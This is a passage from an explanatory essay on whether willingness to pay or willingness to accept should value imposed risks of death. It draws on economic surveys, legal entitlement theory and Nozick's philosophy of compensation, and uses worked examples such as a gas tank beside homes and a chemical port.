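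Much of the problem here comes from judging the two decisions separately. If they are judged together, the $80 million saved pays for the project, and the combined plan passes even with two prices, because 30 deaths prevented at $4 million each ($120 million) outweigh 10 deaths caused at $10 million each ($100 million). The plan fails only if WTA is more than $12 million, or three times WTP, although the New Zealand survey suggests that the gap could easily be that large. The plan also depends on the savings reaching the road budget, and Guria and his co-authors acknowledge that some of the money might go to private individuals in practice.

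A $50 million scheme would move traffic from a busy area to a quieter one, preventing 50 deaths in the busy area and causing 25 in the quieter one. At the WTP rate, the net saving of 25 lives is worth $100 million, twice the cost of the scheme. If officials use WTA for the quieter area, the benefits are still $200 million, but the costs rise to $300 million ($50 million for the scheme and $250 million for the 25 deaths), so they reject it. They might then approve another $50 million scheme that prevented only 20 deaths, as long as it put nobody at greater risk.

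This is the hardest of the three cases for anyone who favours WTA, because combining decisions does not help and the lost lives are real. But the people who gain and those who lose live in different places. Residents of the busy area would pay $200 million for their extra safety, while those in the quieter one would want $250 million to accept the extra danger. The winners could not buy the losers' agreement even if the scheme were free. A single rate hides this disagreement because it values the quieter area's losses at only $100 million.

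Guria and his co-authors think their survey found a real feature of people's preferences, but they want more work on cases like these before governments widely apply a much higher WTA value. They do not conclude that officials should always use WTP.

### Evidence before a departure from WTP

In Viscusi's view, federal reviewers should insist on WTP unless an agency can document that its WTA figures are valid. He argues that neither rational behaviour nor income differences can explain the size of the measured gap between the two.

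Viscusi and the economist Ted Gayer have also proposed a "behavioral transfer test" for deciding when regulators should rely on findings from behavioural economics. An analyst would ask:

- Are the stakes, the decision-makers, the chances to learn and the frequency of decisions similar to those in the market that the policy concerns?
- Does the sample reflect the beliefs and preferences of the people the policy is for?
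- Did participants understand what they were valuing?
- Were their answers consistent, and did they pay enough attention?
- Are the decisions comparable to market decisions in their financial stakes and in the kind of consumer who makes them?
- Did participants have real incentives, and did the study go through peer review?

These are sensible questions to ask about a WTA survey. The New Zealand study does well on several of them but fails on incentives, because nobody had to move house or received any money. WTP surveys usually have the same weakness.

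The study of job changers has real stakes and experienced decision-makers, but it would do badly on the second question if an official used it to value the risk from a new tank. Its subjects were men who chose to change jobs, while many people living near the tank would never have accepted the danger. An analyst who applied the test evenly would therefore have doubts about both prices. Viscusi's rule resolves those doubts in favour of WTP, which also favours the factory owner in a dispute over a new tank.

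## The case for willingness to accept when risk is imposed

Two arguments support counting the woman's loss from a new tank as the $5,000 she would accept instead of the $1,000 she would pay. The first is that she experiences the tank's arrival as a loss from her reference state, and willingness to accept measures losses. The second is that if she has a right not to be exposed, the owner must buy her permission at her price. These arguments depend on different facts and can conflict.

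### Harms as departures from normal

Economists mostly agree in principle that WTA is the right measure of a loss, but in practice they usually use WTP. The economist Jack Knetsch has long objected to this. Knetsch (1994), in *Environmental Valuation*, argued that the correct measure of environmental damage is the compensation people would need for it, which is normally far more than they would pay to avoid it.

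Knetsch, Riyanto and Zong (2012), in *Gain and Loss Domains and the Choice of Welfare Measure*, went further and argued that WTA is also the right measure of many improvements. WTP is the right measure of improvements that take people above the state they regard as normal, as a new recreation centre does. Other improvements only bring people back to normal. These are better described as removing a loss, so WTA is the right measure of them.

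Suppose a lorry spills a toxic chemical in a street of 1,000 people, adding 1 in 10,000 to each resident's risk of death over the next year. Cleaning it up would cost $3 million. Each resident would pay at most $1,000 for the clean-up, but would want $5,000 to go without it. An official who treats the clean-up as a gain will compare its cost with the residents' total WTP of $1 million and leave the chemical where it is, while one who treats it as the removal of a loss will use their total WTA of $5 million and clean the street.

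The official who uses WTP assumes that the residents' reference state changed when the lorry overturned, so that a poisoned street became their normal one. A resident who pays $1,000, the most she would pay for the clean-up, ends up only as well off as she was with the spill. To be as well off as she was before it, she needs either a free clean-up or $5,000 in compensation. Knetsch and colleagues would also use WTA to value a partial clean-up, because a smaller spill is still a harm.

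They also give the example of a man being beaten. Using his WTP to value an end to the beating treats being beaten as his normal state. The example is persuasive partly because nobody has a right to beat him, which is a point about entitlement. Their medical example isolates the reference state better. A patient with a new diagnosis may still regard good health as normal and see treatment as restoring something lost, even though nobody caused the illness.

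The argument therefore covers far more than imposed risks. Drivers know they might crash, but Knetsch and colleagues think drivers may still treat a journey without an accident as their reference state. They conclude that the value of a statistical life should be based on willingness to accept, whether the risk of death is rising or falling, and that surveys of willingness to pay will almost certainly understate it. They consider the extra pay for dangerous work a better basis in principle, though it is hard to estimate.

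The choice between WTA and WTP can affect taxes as well as safety rules. Knetsch (2015) warns in *The Curiously Continuing Saga of Choosing the Measure of Welfare Changes* that neglecting the gap between them also makes it harder to set taxes on pollution and similar harms correctly. Such a tax is supposed to equal the damage, so it will be too low if WTP understates the damage.

### Stolen bicycles and a broken bridge

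Knetsch and colleagues report a survey that compared all four measures by asking students at a Chinese university about the risk of having a bicycle stolen on campus. Every question concerned the same two levels of risk, 5% and 15%. The researchers varied the reference state by telling students that one level or the other was the long-standing one.

| Long-standing risk | Question | Number of answers | Mean | Median |
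|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Most you would pay to lower the risk to 5% | 31 | ¥20.19 | ¥12 |
| 15% | Most you would pay to avoid a return to 15% | 32 | ¥16.53 | ¥11 |
| 5% | Least you would accept to forgo a return to 5% | 35 | ¥46.49 | ¥30 |
| 5% | Least you would accept for a rise to 15% | 37 | ¥41.59 | ¥30 |

Mean WTA was 2.3 times mean WTP for the fall in risk and 2.5 times for the rise. Whether the risk fell or rose made much less difference than the choice between WTA and WTP. If students regard keeping their bicycles as normal, the university should value better security at about ¥46 per student and a cut in security at about ¥42.

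However, the survey does not show that the reference state caused the gap. Students with a long-standing risk of 5% were asked only what they would accept, and those with a long-standing risk of 15% were asked only what they would pay. The higher answers might come from the reference state, from being asked to name a selling price, or from both. Asking students used to a 5% risk what they would pay to keep it, as a fifth question, could have helped separate these explanations. The samples were also small, and no money changed hands. The researchers wanted to demonstrate a pattern, not put an exact value on bicycle security.

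In another survey, transport experts and students compared two projects with the same cost and the same saving in travel time. One ended a detour that drivers had been making since a bridge failed, and the other improved a road. Both groups overwhelmingly preferred to end the detour, which suggests that a working bridge was still their reference state after the loss. They may also have felt that the authorities had a duty to repair what had broken.

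Until better estimates of WTA exist, Knetsch and colleagues suggest that analysts could multiply WTP by 2.6, the median ratio in Horowitz and McConnell's review. This would raise the woman's $1,000 to $2,600 and the VSL of $10 million to $26 million. They admit that the multiplier is arbitrary and hope this will encourage researchers to find something better. The multiplier is also probably too low for health and safety risks.

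### One higher rate for everyone

Using WTA in both directions would remove some of the awkward results that Guria and his co-authors described. If safer roads also count as removing a loss, a death prevented is valued at $10 million, the same as a death caused. The scheme that moves traffic to a quieter area would then have benefits of $500 million and costs of $300 million, so officials would approve it.

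The residents of the quieter area would still not have agreed to the extra danger. The reference-state argument gives more weight to both their loss and the busy area's benefit. Hammitt thinks that when one group benefits and another bears the harm, asking directly whether the benefits justify the harm is more useful than a technical debate about valuation measures. Anyone who thinks the residents should be able to refuse, or at least be paid, needs an argument about their rights.

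### Buying permission

Cohen and Knetsch (1992), in *Judicial Choice and Disparities between Measures of Economic Values*, cite a survey in which duck hunters would pay an average of $247 to save a marsh but would want $1,044 to accept its loss. Suppose a dam worth $600,000 to a company would flood a marsh used by 1,000 such hunters. If the company is entitled to flood the marsh, the hunters would offer at most $247,000 to stop it, so the company builds the dam. If the hunters are entitled to keep the marsh, the company would have to pay them $1,044,000, so the dam is not worth building.

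The hunters' entitlement does not depend on how strongly they feel about losing the marsh. A woman who inherited a house yesterday may have no attachment to it, but a buyer still has to meet her price because she owns it. Her feelings affect how high that price is.

The two arguments can therefore give different answers. Neighbours may get used to an unauthorised tank, but the owner still has no right to keep it there. If the owner has always had the right to install a tank but has never done so, the neighbours will feel its arrival as a loss, but the owner does not need to buy their permission. When an illness has no human cause, nobody was obliged to ask the patient's permission.

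### Who sets the price

The law can protect a right not to be exposed to risk in different ways. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguish between who has an entitlement and how the law protects it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder agrees to. Under a liability rule, they can take or destroy it without the holder's agreement, as long as they pay a price that a court or another public body sets.

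If a property rule protects the woman, the owner has to pay her $5,000 a year or do without the tank, and she can refuse any sum. If a liability rule protects her, the owner can install the tank and pay whatever the court decides. The court may try to estimate her WTA, but she can't change the award by saying she would have asked for more.

Court-set compensation can fall below WTA because a court cannot observe what something is worth to its holder. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a landowner who says his plot is worth $12,000 to him, although several neighbours have sold identical plots for $10,000. He might be overstating its value to get a higher price, or he might be deeply attached to the land. When a government takes land for public use, it usually pays an "objective" value, knowing that this may be too much or too little.

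A court has even less evidence when it prices a risk, because neighbours rarely sell permission to endanger them. Suppose it falls back on a VSL of $10 million based on WTP. It will multiply that by the added risk of 1 in 10,000 and award the woman $1,000 a year. The tank is worth $4,000 per neighbour to the owner, who will pay the award and build it. The woman will receive $4,000 less than she needs to be as well off as before, and the tank would not have been worth building at her price.

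### When one person refuses

Property rules let people set their own prices, but they can block projects that would benefit everyone involved. Calabresi and Melamed describe a tract of land called Guidacres, which 1,000 people own in equal plots. Each owner values their plot at $8,000, so the whole tract is worth $8 million to them. A nearby town wants it for a park, and its 100,000 citizens would each pay $100, for a total of $10 million. A sale at any price between $8 million and $10 million would leave both sides better off. But if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000 each, hoping for a larger share of the $2 million difference, the total price will exceed $10 million and the town will not buy the land.

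Risks can be harder to negotiate than land, because a town might design its park around an owner who won't sell, but a factory can't exempt one resident from the danger of a tank that threatens the whole street. Some people will also refuse sincerely, not to get a better offer. If 18% of households near the factory refused any sum, as in the New Zealand survey, and did so independently, the chance that all of them would name a price would be about one in seven for ten households and one in fifty for twenty.

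Everyday risks would require an impossible number of negotiations. If people had a property right not to be injured by accident, drivers would have to buy permission in advance from everyone they might hit. Calabresi and Melamed think requiring such bargains would prevent many worthwhile activities. This is one of their main reasons for supporting liability rules, which let an activity go ahead without everyone's agreement.

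Bargaining is not easy either when the party that creates the risk holds the entitlement. The neighbours would then have to raise money together to stop the tank, and some might pretend not to care, hoping that others would pay. In the Guidacres example, a citizen who values the park at $100 might claim it is worth only $50, or nothing.

A defender of WTA can accept a liability rule but argue for a higher award. The court could base the award on surveys of WTA instead of a VSL based on WTP. If it set the award at $5,000, the owner would not build the tank, and no single neighbour would have a veto. People who would refuse any sum would still lose the right to refuse, so this compromise protects the typical neighbour better than the most reluctant one.

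### Who decides what is normal

A court that uses prices to decide who has a right can reason in a circle. *Willingness to Pay vs. Willingness to Accept* (Hoffman and Spitzer, 1993) illustrates this with an English case, *Bolton v. Stone*. A batsman hit a ball over a cricket club's fence, and it struck Bessie Stone, who lived across the street. She sued the club for negligence, arguing that it should have put up a higher fence.

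One test of negligence compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it should prevent. Hoffman and Spitzer suppose that a higher fence would cost the club $100, and that Stone would pay $50 to be free of the risk but would need $150 to accept it. The club is then negligent only if the court uses WTA rather than WTP. To choose between them, the court needs to know whether Stone had a right to be free of the risk, but that is part of what the comparison was supposed to settle.

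The reference state can settle which price to use only if people agree on what is normal. Knetsch had proposed using WTA for benefits that people currently enjoy, such as clean air, and giving less weight to benefits that are less secure. Hoffman and Spitzer point out that this has two possible meanings, one of which is to weight the two prices by the chance that a court will uphold the right. If the woman has a 60% chance of winning, her loss counts as 60% of $5,000 plus 40% of $1,000, or $3,400. This may help an official who has to predict a judgment, but it cannot help the judge, whose decision determines the chance.

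It could also mean relying on what people believe is normal, whatever the law says. People may not report those beliefs honestly when money depends on the answer, and they may disagree. The factory's owner may see storing gas as an ordinary part of business, while the neighbours think a street without it is normal. Hoffman and Spitzer argue that a judge needs a moral theory to choose between such views. The law can also change what people want. In another of their examples, a homeowner would pay only $100 for cleaner air near a smelter, but would want $1,000 to give it up once he had a right to it.

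Knetsch and colleagues accept that the reference state may be unclear in some cases and that finding it is mostly a matter for research. They expect less doubt about sudden events such as spills and robberies, which is plausible, since few people would call a fresh oil spill normal. The reference state is harder to identify when a factory has slowly become more dangerous.

The entitlement argument can avoid circularity if something other than the disputed price determines who has the right. Calabresi and Melamed suggest placing the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. If it is unclear who that is, they suggest placing the cost on whoever can most easily negotiate to correct a mistaken decision. A society may also assign rights according to how it wants to distribute wealth. The factory's owner probably knows more about the gas than the neighbours do, and does not have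 to organise a street before negotiating. Both points favour giving the neighbours the entitlement, although someone who knowingly moves in beside an old factory has a weaker case.

### The reward for acting first

If officials always treat the present situation as normal, the owner can gain by installing the tank before anyone objects. An owner who asks first will be refused, because the tank is worth $4,000 per neighbour to the owner and each neighbour wants $5,000 to accept it. But suppose the owner installs it secretly and nobody complains for ten years. By then the neighbours have grown used to it, and when an official asks what they would pay to have it removed, they offer $1,000 each. This is less than the $4,000 per neighbour the owner would lose, so the tank stays. The danger has not changed, but the official has asked a WTP question instead of a WTA question.

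The people who minded the tank most may also have moved away by then, and the people who replaced them may never have known the street without it. The owner may have become attached to the tank and want more to give it up than it was worth at the start, though Hoffman and Spitzer leave open the possibility that the gap between the two prices exists only for consumers, not businesses.

Some legal rules already favour whoever has possession. Cohen and Knetsch describe a seller who lets a buyer take a car before paying for it in full, but keeps ownership until then. The first buyer then agrees to sell the car to a second buyer, who pays $500 down. The original seller wins the dispute over ownership if they discover this before the second buyer receives the car, but after delivery the second buyer wins. Cohen and Knetsch think such rules make sense because taking away what someone already has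 hurts more than denying them something they expected. They apply the same idea to adverse possession, under which a person who occupies land for long enough can become its owner.

That reasoning is more attractive for the second buyer, who may have done nothing wrong, than for an owner who installed a tank without permission. It also shows that concern for losses can favour the owner rather than the victim once the owner has something to lose.

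Knetsch and his co-authors reply that adapting to a harm does not necessarily change a person's reference state. People who learn to cope with a disability may suffer less from it, so a cure may be worth less to them, but they may still regard good health as normal. Their loss is then smaller, but WTA is still the right measure of it. The preference for ending the bridge detour fits this view, but it is weak evidence about a hazard that people have lived beside for decades.

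Even if the reply is correct, it only reduces the reward for acting first. If the neighbours' WTA falls from $5,000 to $3,000 as they get used to the tank, it will be below the $4,000 the tank is worth to its owner. Officials who use WTA throughout would still refuse the tank before it is installed but let it stay afterwards. To remove the reward, they would have to use the WTA from before the tank arrived.

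Defenders of WTA can justify using that earlier price by taking legitimate expectations, rather than the status quo, as the baseline. The neighbours could legitimately expect that nobody would store toxic gas beside their homes without permission. Hiding the tank did not change that or give the owner a legitimate expectation of keeping it. But an official has to know who was entitled to what to decide which expectations are legitimate, so this defence relies partly on the entitlement argument. It may also require officials to use a baseline that nobody living there remembers. Someone who grew up beside the tank might not want it removed, but the owner would still need permission to keep it.

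## The case that neither price can justify imposing a risk

Suppose the factory's owner installs the tank without asking anyone, then sends the woman a cheque for $5,000 every year. She is as well off as before by her own estimate, but she has not agreed, and she might have held out for $7,000 if the owner had asked. Some philosophers argue that paying people their WTA is no substitute for getting their consent. Hammitt, an economist, doubts either price for a different reason, which is that the two can support opposite decisions about the same project.

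### Paying without asking

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a moral boundary around each person that others may cross with that person's consent. He asks when, if ever, they may cross it without consent and pay compensation instead.

Nozick defines full compensation as a payment that leaves the victim no worse off than if nobody had crossed the boundary. For the woman this is her WTA of $5,000. "Market compensation" is the price the two sides would have agreed on beforehand, and it is usually higher. If the tank is worth $8,000 a year per neighbour to the owner, any price between $5,000 and $8,000 benefits both sides. An owner who builds first and pays $5,000 afterwards keeps the whole $3,000 difference. Nozick sees no reason why one side should get all of it, and thinks negotiation is the best way to find the right price. So even a court that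 measured the neighbours' WTA perfectly would give the owner a better deal than negotiating beforehand might have.

Some acts also frighten people who know they will receive full compensation. A man who hears that someone slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think that person lucky. If a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," he will spend the month afraid. The stranger could also pay his victims for their fear, but a rule that allowed such attacks would frighten many people who were never attacked, and nobody would compensate them. Nozick would prohibit acts of this kind. The argument does not cover every loss, since few people would spend a month afraid that someone might take their car and pay for it in full.

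A 1 in 10,000 risk from one tank may be too small to frighten the neighbours, though several such risks together might. Nozick also concedes that people who grow up with a danger may learn to tolerate it, and fear would then not be a very deep reason for prohibiting it. Other reasons are that allowing people to cross boundaries for a fee treats their victims as means to an end, that some injuries may be impossible to compensate, and that the person who causes the harm may not have the money to pay for it.

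Nozick would allow some acts that lack consent. Punishing people for accidents would make everyone's life insecure, and sometimes nobody can tell beforehand who the victim will be. An act may then be permissible with compensation if it does not cause fear and its benefits are great enough, although Nozick admits he has no precise rule for how great they must be. It is not enough that negotiating beforehand would cost slightly more than paying compensation afterwards.

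This exception would not help the factory's owner much, because the neighbours are easy to identify and live within walking distance. One of them might refuse to sell, but Nozick does not count a refusal as an excuse for acting without consent.

Nozick developed these ideas while trying to show that a minimal state could be compatible with natural rights. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026) argues that the attempt fails at every step. The objections to paying people for a risk without first asking their permission do not depend on whether that attempt succeeds.

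### Paying to be left alone

Nozick's account also conflicts with making the neighbours buy their safety. Nozick thinks residents who stop a manufacturer from using a very risky process clearly do not have to compensate it for the lost profit. But if a driver with epilepsy has to give up driving for other people's safety, the people protected should compensate the driver, perhaps by paying for taxis. Almost everyone else may drive, so the ban leaves this driver at a disadvantage compared with the normal situation. A manufacturer with other profitable options does not suffer such a disadvantage.

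Some offers to refrain from doing harm resemble a protection racket. Suppose an owner has no use for a tank but announces plans to install one so that the neighbours will pay to stop it. A survey might correctly find that each neighbour would pay $3,000. But the owner made the threat only to get that money, so the neighbours would be no worse off if the law made such payments impossible. Their WTP measures how much they want to avoid the tank, but it doesn't entitle the owner to the money.

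### The paralysis objection

A right not to be exposed to any risk without consent seems to forbid almost everything, from driving a car to lighting a gas stove. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, discusses two replies to this objection. One is to set a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights, and the other is to accept that rights are not absolute.

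A principled threshold is hard to find. Nozick points out that the natural-rights tradition treats stealing even a penny as a violation. A 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying someone's $1,000 bicycle has an expected cost of ten cents, so the tradition's defenders cannot easily dismiss it as too small to matter.

*Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy 1997) gives an example in which a threshold leads to a strange result. Smith has a noxious chemical and does not want to pay for its safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour will face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people will each face a 1 in a million risk. With a threshold between those two risks, only using the pond would violate anyone's rights. Yet using the river would cause one death on average, 100,000 times as many as using the pond. McCarthy admits that philosophers have no settled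 theory of how the rights of many people add up, so the example is not decisive.

McCarthy therefore thinks that people have a right against all imposed risks, even tiny ones, but that others may sometimes infringe it. The argument builds on work by the philosopher Judith Thomson. Suppose that while you are away on holiday, someone suddenly needs a little of your medicine to survive. They may take it without asking, but they then owe you compensation, which suggests that they infringed a right of yours even though they did nothing wrong. If you needed it to survive too, it would be wrong for them to take it. Whether someone may infringe a right depends on how far the good this does outweighs the burden on the person who holds the right, and McCarthy thinks the good should probably be much greater.

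McCarthy measures the burden of a risk as the severity of the harm multiplied by its probability. A 0.1 chance of a harm of 10 units is as great a burden as a 0.01 chance of a harm of 100 units, because both come to 1 unit. Ordinary driving imposes such a small burden that a little convenience can justify it. Speeding requires a better reason, such as getting an injured person to hospital, and in normal circumstances nothing would justify exposing a stranger to a very high dose of radiation.

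This avoids paralysis, but an official applying it to the tank would again have to choose between WTP and WTA. The owner's gain of $4,000 per neighbour outweighs the burden if the official measures it by WTP, but not by WTA. McCarthy assumes that a suitable measure of harm exists without saying what it is. Consent could make the choice unnecessary, and McCarthy thinks that people should normally ask for it before infringing a right, unless asking would be too difficult. But they do not always have to obtain it, so the neighbours get less protection than Nozick would give them.

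Whether it is wrong to impose a risk may depend on more than the size of the risk. A Sunday driver who imposes a 1 in a million risk of death on Jones seems to do nothing wrong, but someone who gets the same pleasure from firing a million-chamber gun, loaded with one bullet, at Jones does seem to act wrongly. McCarthy suggests that the difference may lie in what each person intends. A VSL cannot reflect this difference, because it puts the same value on both risks.

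### Exchanges that people would accept

Charles Fried, whose proposal Nozick describes, thought that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death. Each person would accept a little danger from others in return for the freedom to impose a similar danger on them. A pedestrian who also drives, for example, gets the freedom to drive in return for the risk from other people's cars.

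Not everyone benefits equally. Nozick gives the example of a child who dies from one of these risks before being old enough to impose them on anyone else. Paying people for each risk they face would be fairer but enormously cumbersome. Fried's exchange also does little to justify the tank, because the neighbours impose no comparable risk on its owner. The owner could argue that the neighbours benefit from living in an industrial society, but people who live far from any tank also get that benefit.

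Fried's argument is about what people would accept, and few drivers or pedestrians have ever been asked. The owner might similarly argue that because the woman would take $5,000, sending it to her is as good as getting her agreement. Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, argues that such hypothetical consent can sometimes matter morally. Enoch separates two concerns about autonomy. Nonalienation is roughly about whether a person's life fits their own values, and sovereignty is about whether they have the final say over it. A payment that reflects how much the woman values her safety may respect her values, but it does not give her the final say. Hypothetical consent is a better defence for a driver, who cannot ask every pedestrian, than for an owner who could have asked and chose not to.

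### Paying for exposure or for injury

Even if people are permitted to impose some risks without consent, they may still owe compensation. Endörfer regards compensation for the resulting harms as an important part of any compromise between banning very beneficial activities and simply permitting them.

McCarthy compares two ways of paying compensation for risk. Under the Direct Payment Rule, whoever imposes a risk pays everyone who faces it. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, they pay only the people who suffer harm, but compensate them fully. If someone imposes a 1 in 10 risk of a $100 loss on you, they could give you $10 now or promise you $100 if the loss happens. You will be no worse off with the $10 if you care only about the average outcome, or with the promise if you can rely on it.

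McCarthy thinks the Natural Lottery Rule is better for most risks because it is much easier to follow. For a 1 in 10,000 risk, someone who pays for every exposure pays 10,000 times as often in the long run as someone who pays only for injuries. It is also easier to find the people who were injured than everyone who was in danger, and nobody needs to know how large the risk was.

The promise is worth much less if the harm is death, because the victim cannot receive the money. Nozick suggests that when death cannot be compensated, the next best policy might be to pay everyone who faces the risk. Alternatively, the owner could owe money to the victim's estate, and people could sell their right to that money while they are alive. If the owner would owe $10 million for the woman's death, a company would pay her at most $1,000 for a year's claim, since her risk is 1 in 10,000. For her to get the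 $5,000 she needs, the owner would have to owe at least $50 million. The $10 million and $50 million are the same as the VSLs calculated from her WTP and WTA.

The promise is also worth less if the owner might not be able to keep it. An accident that killed a whole street could bankrupt the factory. Nozick asks whether a society may forbid people to impose risks when they have neither the money nor the insurance to cover them. Forbidding all such risks would severely restrict freedom, but allowing them means that some people will be harmed by others who cannot compensate them. Requiring the factory to carry insurance is easier to defend than requiring it of everyone who lights a stove, because the factory could cause more harm and has more money to pay for it.

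WTA has a limited role under these arguments. Someone who is allowed to impose a risk without asking the people exposed to it should pay them at least their WTA, the amount that leaves them no worse off. If those people can negotiate, they may ask for more, or refuse any sum, as many survey respondents do.

### When the same project passes and fails

Economists often judge a project by whether the people who gain could compensate those who lose, without requiring them to do so. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed different tests. A project passes Kaldor's test if the gainers could pay the losers enough to accept it and still be better off. It passes Hicks's test if the losers could not pay the gainers enough to give it up.

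Suppose a chemical port would benefit one town and endanger another. Residents of the first town would pay up to $100 million for the port, or accept at least $150 million to forgo it. Residents of the second would pay up to $60 million to stop it, or accept at least $300 million to live with it.

| Method | Value of the gains | Value of the losses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldor's test | $100m (WTP) | $300m (WTA) | Reject |
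| Hicks's test | $150m (WTA) | $60m (WTP) | Approve |
| WTP for both groups | $100m | $60m | Approve |
| WTA for both groups | $150m | $300m | Reject |

The port fails Kaldor's test because the gainers can offer the losers $100 million, but the losers want $300 million. It passes Hicks's test because the losers can offer the gainers only $60 million to give up the port, but the gainers want $150 million. The tests start from different situations, since the gainers have to buy the change in Kaldor's and the losers have to buy the status quo in Hicks's.

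Economists have known about this kind of conflict since Tibor Scitovsky pointed it out in 1941. *CBA Generalized*, an economics paper about these tests, recounts that many writers have argued that the conflict invalidates the whole approach, but that many economists still use it.

Hammitt argues that a large gap between WTA and WTP makes conflicts more likely. Suppose that WTA is *r* times WTP for both groups, that the gainers would pay *G* for the project, and that the losers would pay *L* to stop it. The project passes Kaldor's test if *G* is more than *rL*, and passes Hicks's test if *rG* is more than *L*. The tests therefore disagree whenever

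*L* ÷ *r* < *G* < *rL*.

If the ratio of WTA to WTP is 1.1, Kaldor's and Hicks's tests give different results only when *G* is between about 91% and 110% of *L*. If the ratio is 5, close to Tuncel and Hammitt's average for health and safety, the results differ whenever *G* is between a fifth of *L* and five times *L*. Many real projects could fall within that range. If nobody's WTA is lower than their WTP, Kaldor's test is stricter, because any project that passes it also passes Hicks's.

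### One person, one decision

Hammitt thinks that the conflict should not arise when the same people receive the benefits and bear the costs. Suppose a water filter would cost each resident of a town $200 a year. One resident would pay $100 for the extra safety but says she would want $500 to go without it. She should vote against the filter if judged by her WTP, but for it if judged by her WTA. But she is choosing between only two outcomes, having the filter and paying $200 or having no filter and keeping the $200, and her preference between them cannot depend on whether she considers what she would pay or what she would accept.

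The town could describe both outcomes and ask which she prefers. The reference state might still influence her answer, which could depend on whether the town described the filter as an improvement or as a return to clean water. But the town would at least be asking about the decision she faces instead of inferring her preference from two different prices.

The port is different because no resident of either town has to weigh the whole gain against the whole loss. One town can consistently favor the port while the other consistently opposes it. Better survey methods might change the four prices, but they cannot turn a disagreement between two towns into one person's choice. Hammitt therefore prefers to ask directly whether the gains justify the harm.

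In 2022, the economist Z. S. Brown published a paper on how policies distribute gains and losses, the gap between WTP and WTA, and the Kaldor–Hicks tests. In a lecture for North Carolina State University's GES Center, Brown described benefit–cost analysis as having an "inherent indeterminism". How wealth is distributed also affects the port decision. If the endangered town is poor, its residents may be unable to offer even $60 million, so the port is more likely to pass Hicks's test even though it is just as dangerous.

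### Judging the harm openly

An official who took Hammitt's advice would begin with the tank's effects. If it endangers 1,000 neighbours, it will cause one death every ten years on average, and it will earn the owner $4 million a year. The official would also ask whether the owner could store less gas or keep it farther away, whether the neighbours share in the benefits, and whether they already face more danger than other people.

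Such a judgment leaves more room for favouritism than a calculation, since an official could call almost any gain sufficient. It also still involves some pricing of risk. The owner's $4 million a year comes to $40 million for each expected death. An official who approves the tank because of this money must think it enough to justify a death, while one who refuses must think it too little or have another reason, such as the neighbours' lack of consent. If the official stated that figure and the reasons openly, the neighbours could more easily challenge the decision, and others could more easily check whether the official treats similar risks alike.

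An official who decided that the port's benefits justify its harms would still have to decide how much the losers should receive. If the gainers paid them $60 million, the gainers would still be $40 million better off, but the losers would be $240 million short of full compensation. The official might think this fairer than paying nothing. Nozick would consider it too little, because he holds that people who benefit from a polluting activity should actually compensate those who suffer from it. In his example of airport noise, the airlines might pay to soundproof nearby houses and then make up any remaining loss in the houses' value.

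The port's backers could do something similar. Suppose safer storage would cost $40 million and reduce the losers' WTA from $300 million to $50 million. The gainers could then pay for the storage and compensate the losers with $10 million to spare, and the port would pass both tests. They could also offer the endangered town a deal it might accept.

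## Whether ordinary economic theory explains the gap

Viscusi's case for WTP rests partly on the claim that rational behaviour cannot explain why people ask for so much more than they would pay. If it could, the woman beside the factory might be making no mistake if she would pay only $1,000 to remove a tank but want $5,000 to accept one. Standard theory allows for a gap because wealth limits what people can pay but not what they can receive, and because money cannot easily replace everything they might lose.

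### How much more she would pay if she were richer

Suppose the woman takes $5,000 to live beside the tank. Because that is the least she would accept, she is as well off as she would be with no tank and her original $200,000, so she would give back the whole $5,000 to get rid of the tank. Her WTP for its removal is $1,000 when she has $200,000, but $5,000 when she has $205,000.

The same reasoning applies to anyone whose preferences are consistent and do not depend on a reference state. If *y* is the money a person has, and WTP(*y*) is what they would pay when they have that much, then

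WTP(*y* + WTA) = WTA.

Weber (2003), in *An exact relation between willingness to pay and willingness to accept*, showed that economists can calculate either price from the other if they know how it varies with income. In this theory the two prices can differ only if people would pay more when they are richer, and the size of the gap shows how much more. An extra $5,000 raises the woman's WTP by $4,000, so she would put 80 cents of each extra dollar towards removing the tank. The general formula for this share, which the economist Robert Sugden derived, is

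1 − WTP ÷ WTA.

Few people would behave like this. The woman's wealth has grown by 2.5%, and the amount she would pay to escape a 1 in 10,000 risk has grown by 400%. If her WTP rose only in proportion to her wealth, she would ask for about $1,005 to accept the tank.

### Goods that money cannot replace

Someone who sells a candy bar can buy another at the nearest shop, so they have no reason to demand much more than the shop charges. A buyer has no reason to pay much more than that either, so both prices should be close to the shop's. People can't buy a replacement for good health, so no similar price limits what they ask for in return for accepting a risk of losing it.

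Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, worked out how much difference this could make. Many economists had taken earlier work by Alan Randall and John Stoll to mean that the two prices should be about equal when the sums are small compared with income. Hanemann argued that this neglected substitution, and that the gap depends on the ratio

*ξ* = *η* ÷ *σ*.

Here *η* is the income elasticity of demand, the percentage increase in the amount of the good a person would want if their income rose by 1%. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily other goods can replace it. The ratio *η*/*σ*, written *ξ*, is the percentage by which the value of a little more of the good rises when income rises by 1%. If *η* is 1, *ξ* is 0.1 for a good that is easy to replace (*σ* = 10) and 10 for a good that is hard to replace (*σ* = 0.1).

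If wealth and survival were perfect substitutes, the indifference curves between them would be straight and WTA would equal WTP. The harder it is to replace safety with other things, the more sharply the curves bend and the further WTA rises above WTP. As the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, approaches zero, the gap can grow without limit, so a large gap does not in itself prove irrationality.

For a small risk, however, even a high value of *ξ* has little effect, because the payment hardly changes the person's wealth. With a *ξ* of 10, the woman would ask for roughly $1,050 to accept the tank, far less than $5,000.

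### Candy bars and contaminated food

In *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Shogren, Shin and colleagues (1994) tested Hanemann's idea with real money and food. They recruited 142 students at Iowa State University and assigned each to either buy or sell throughout the experiment.

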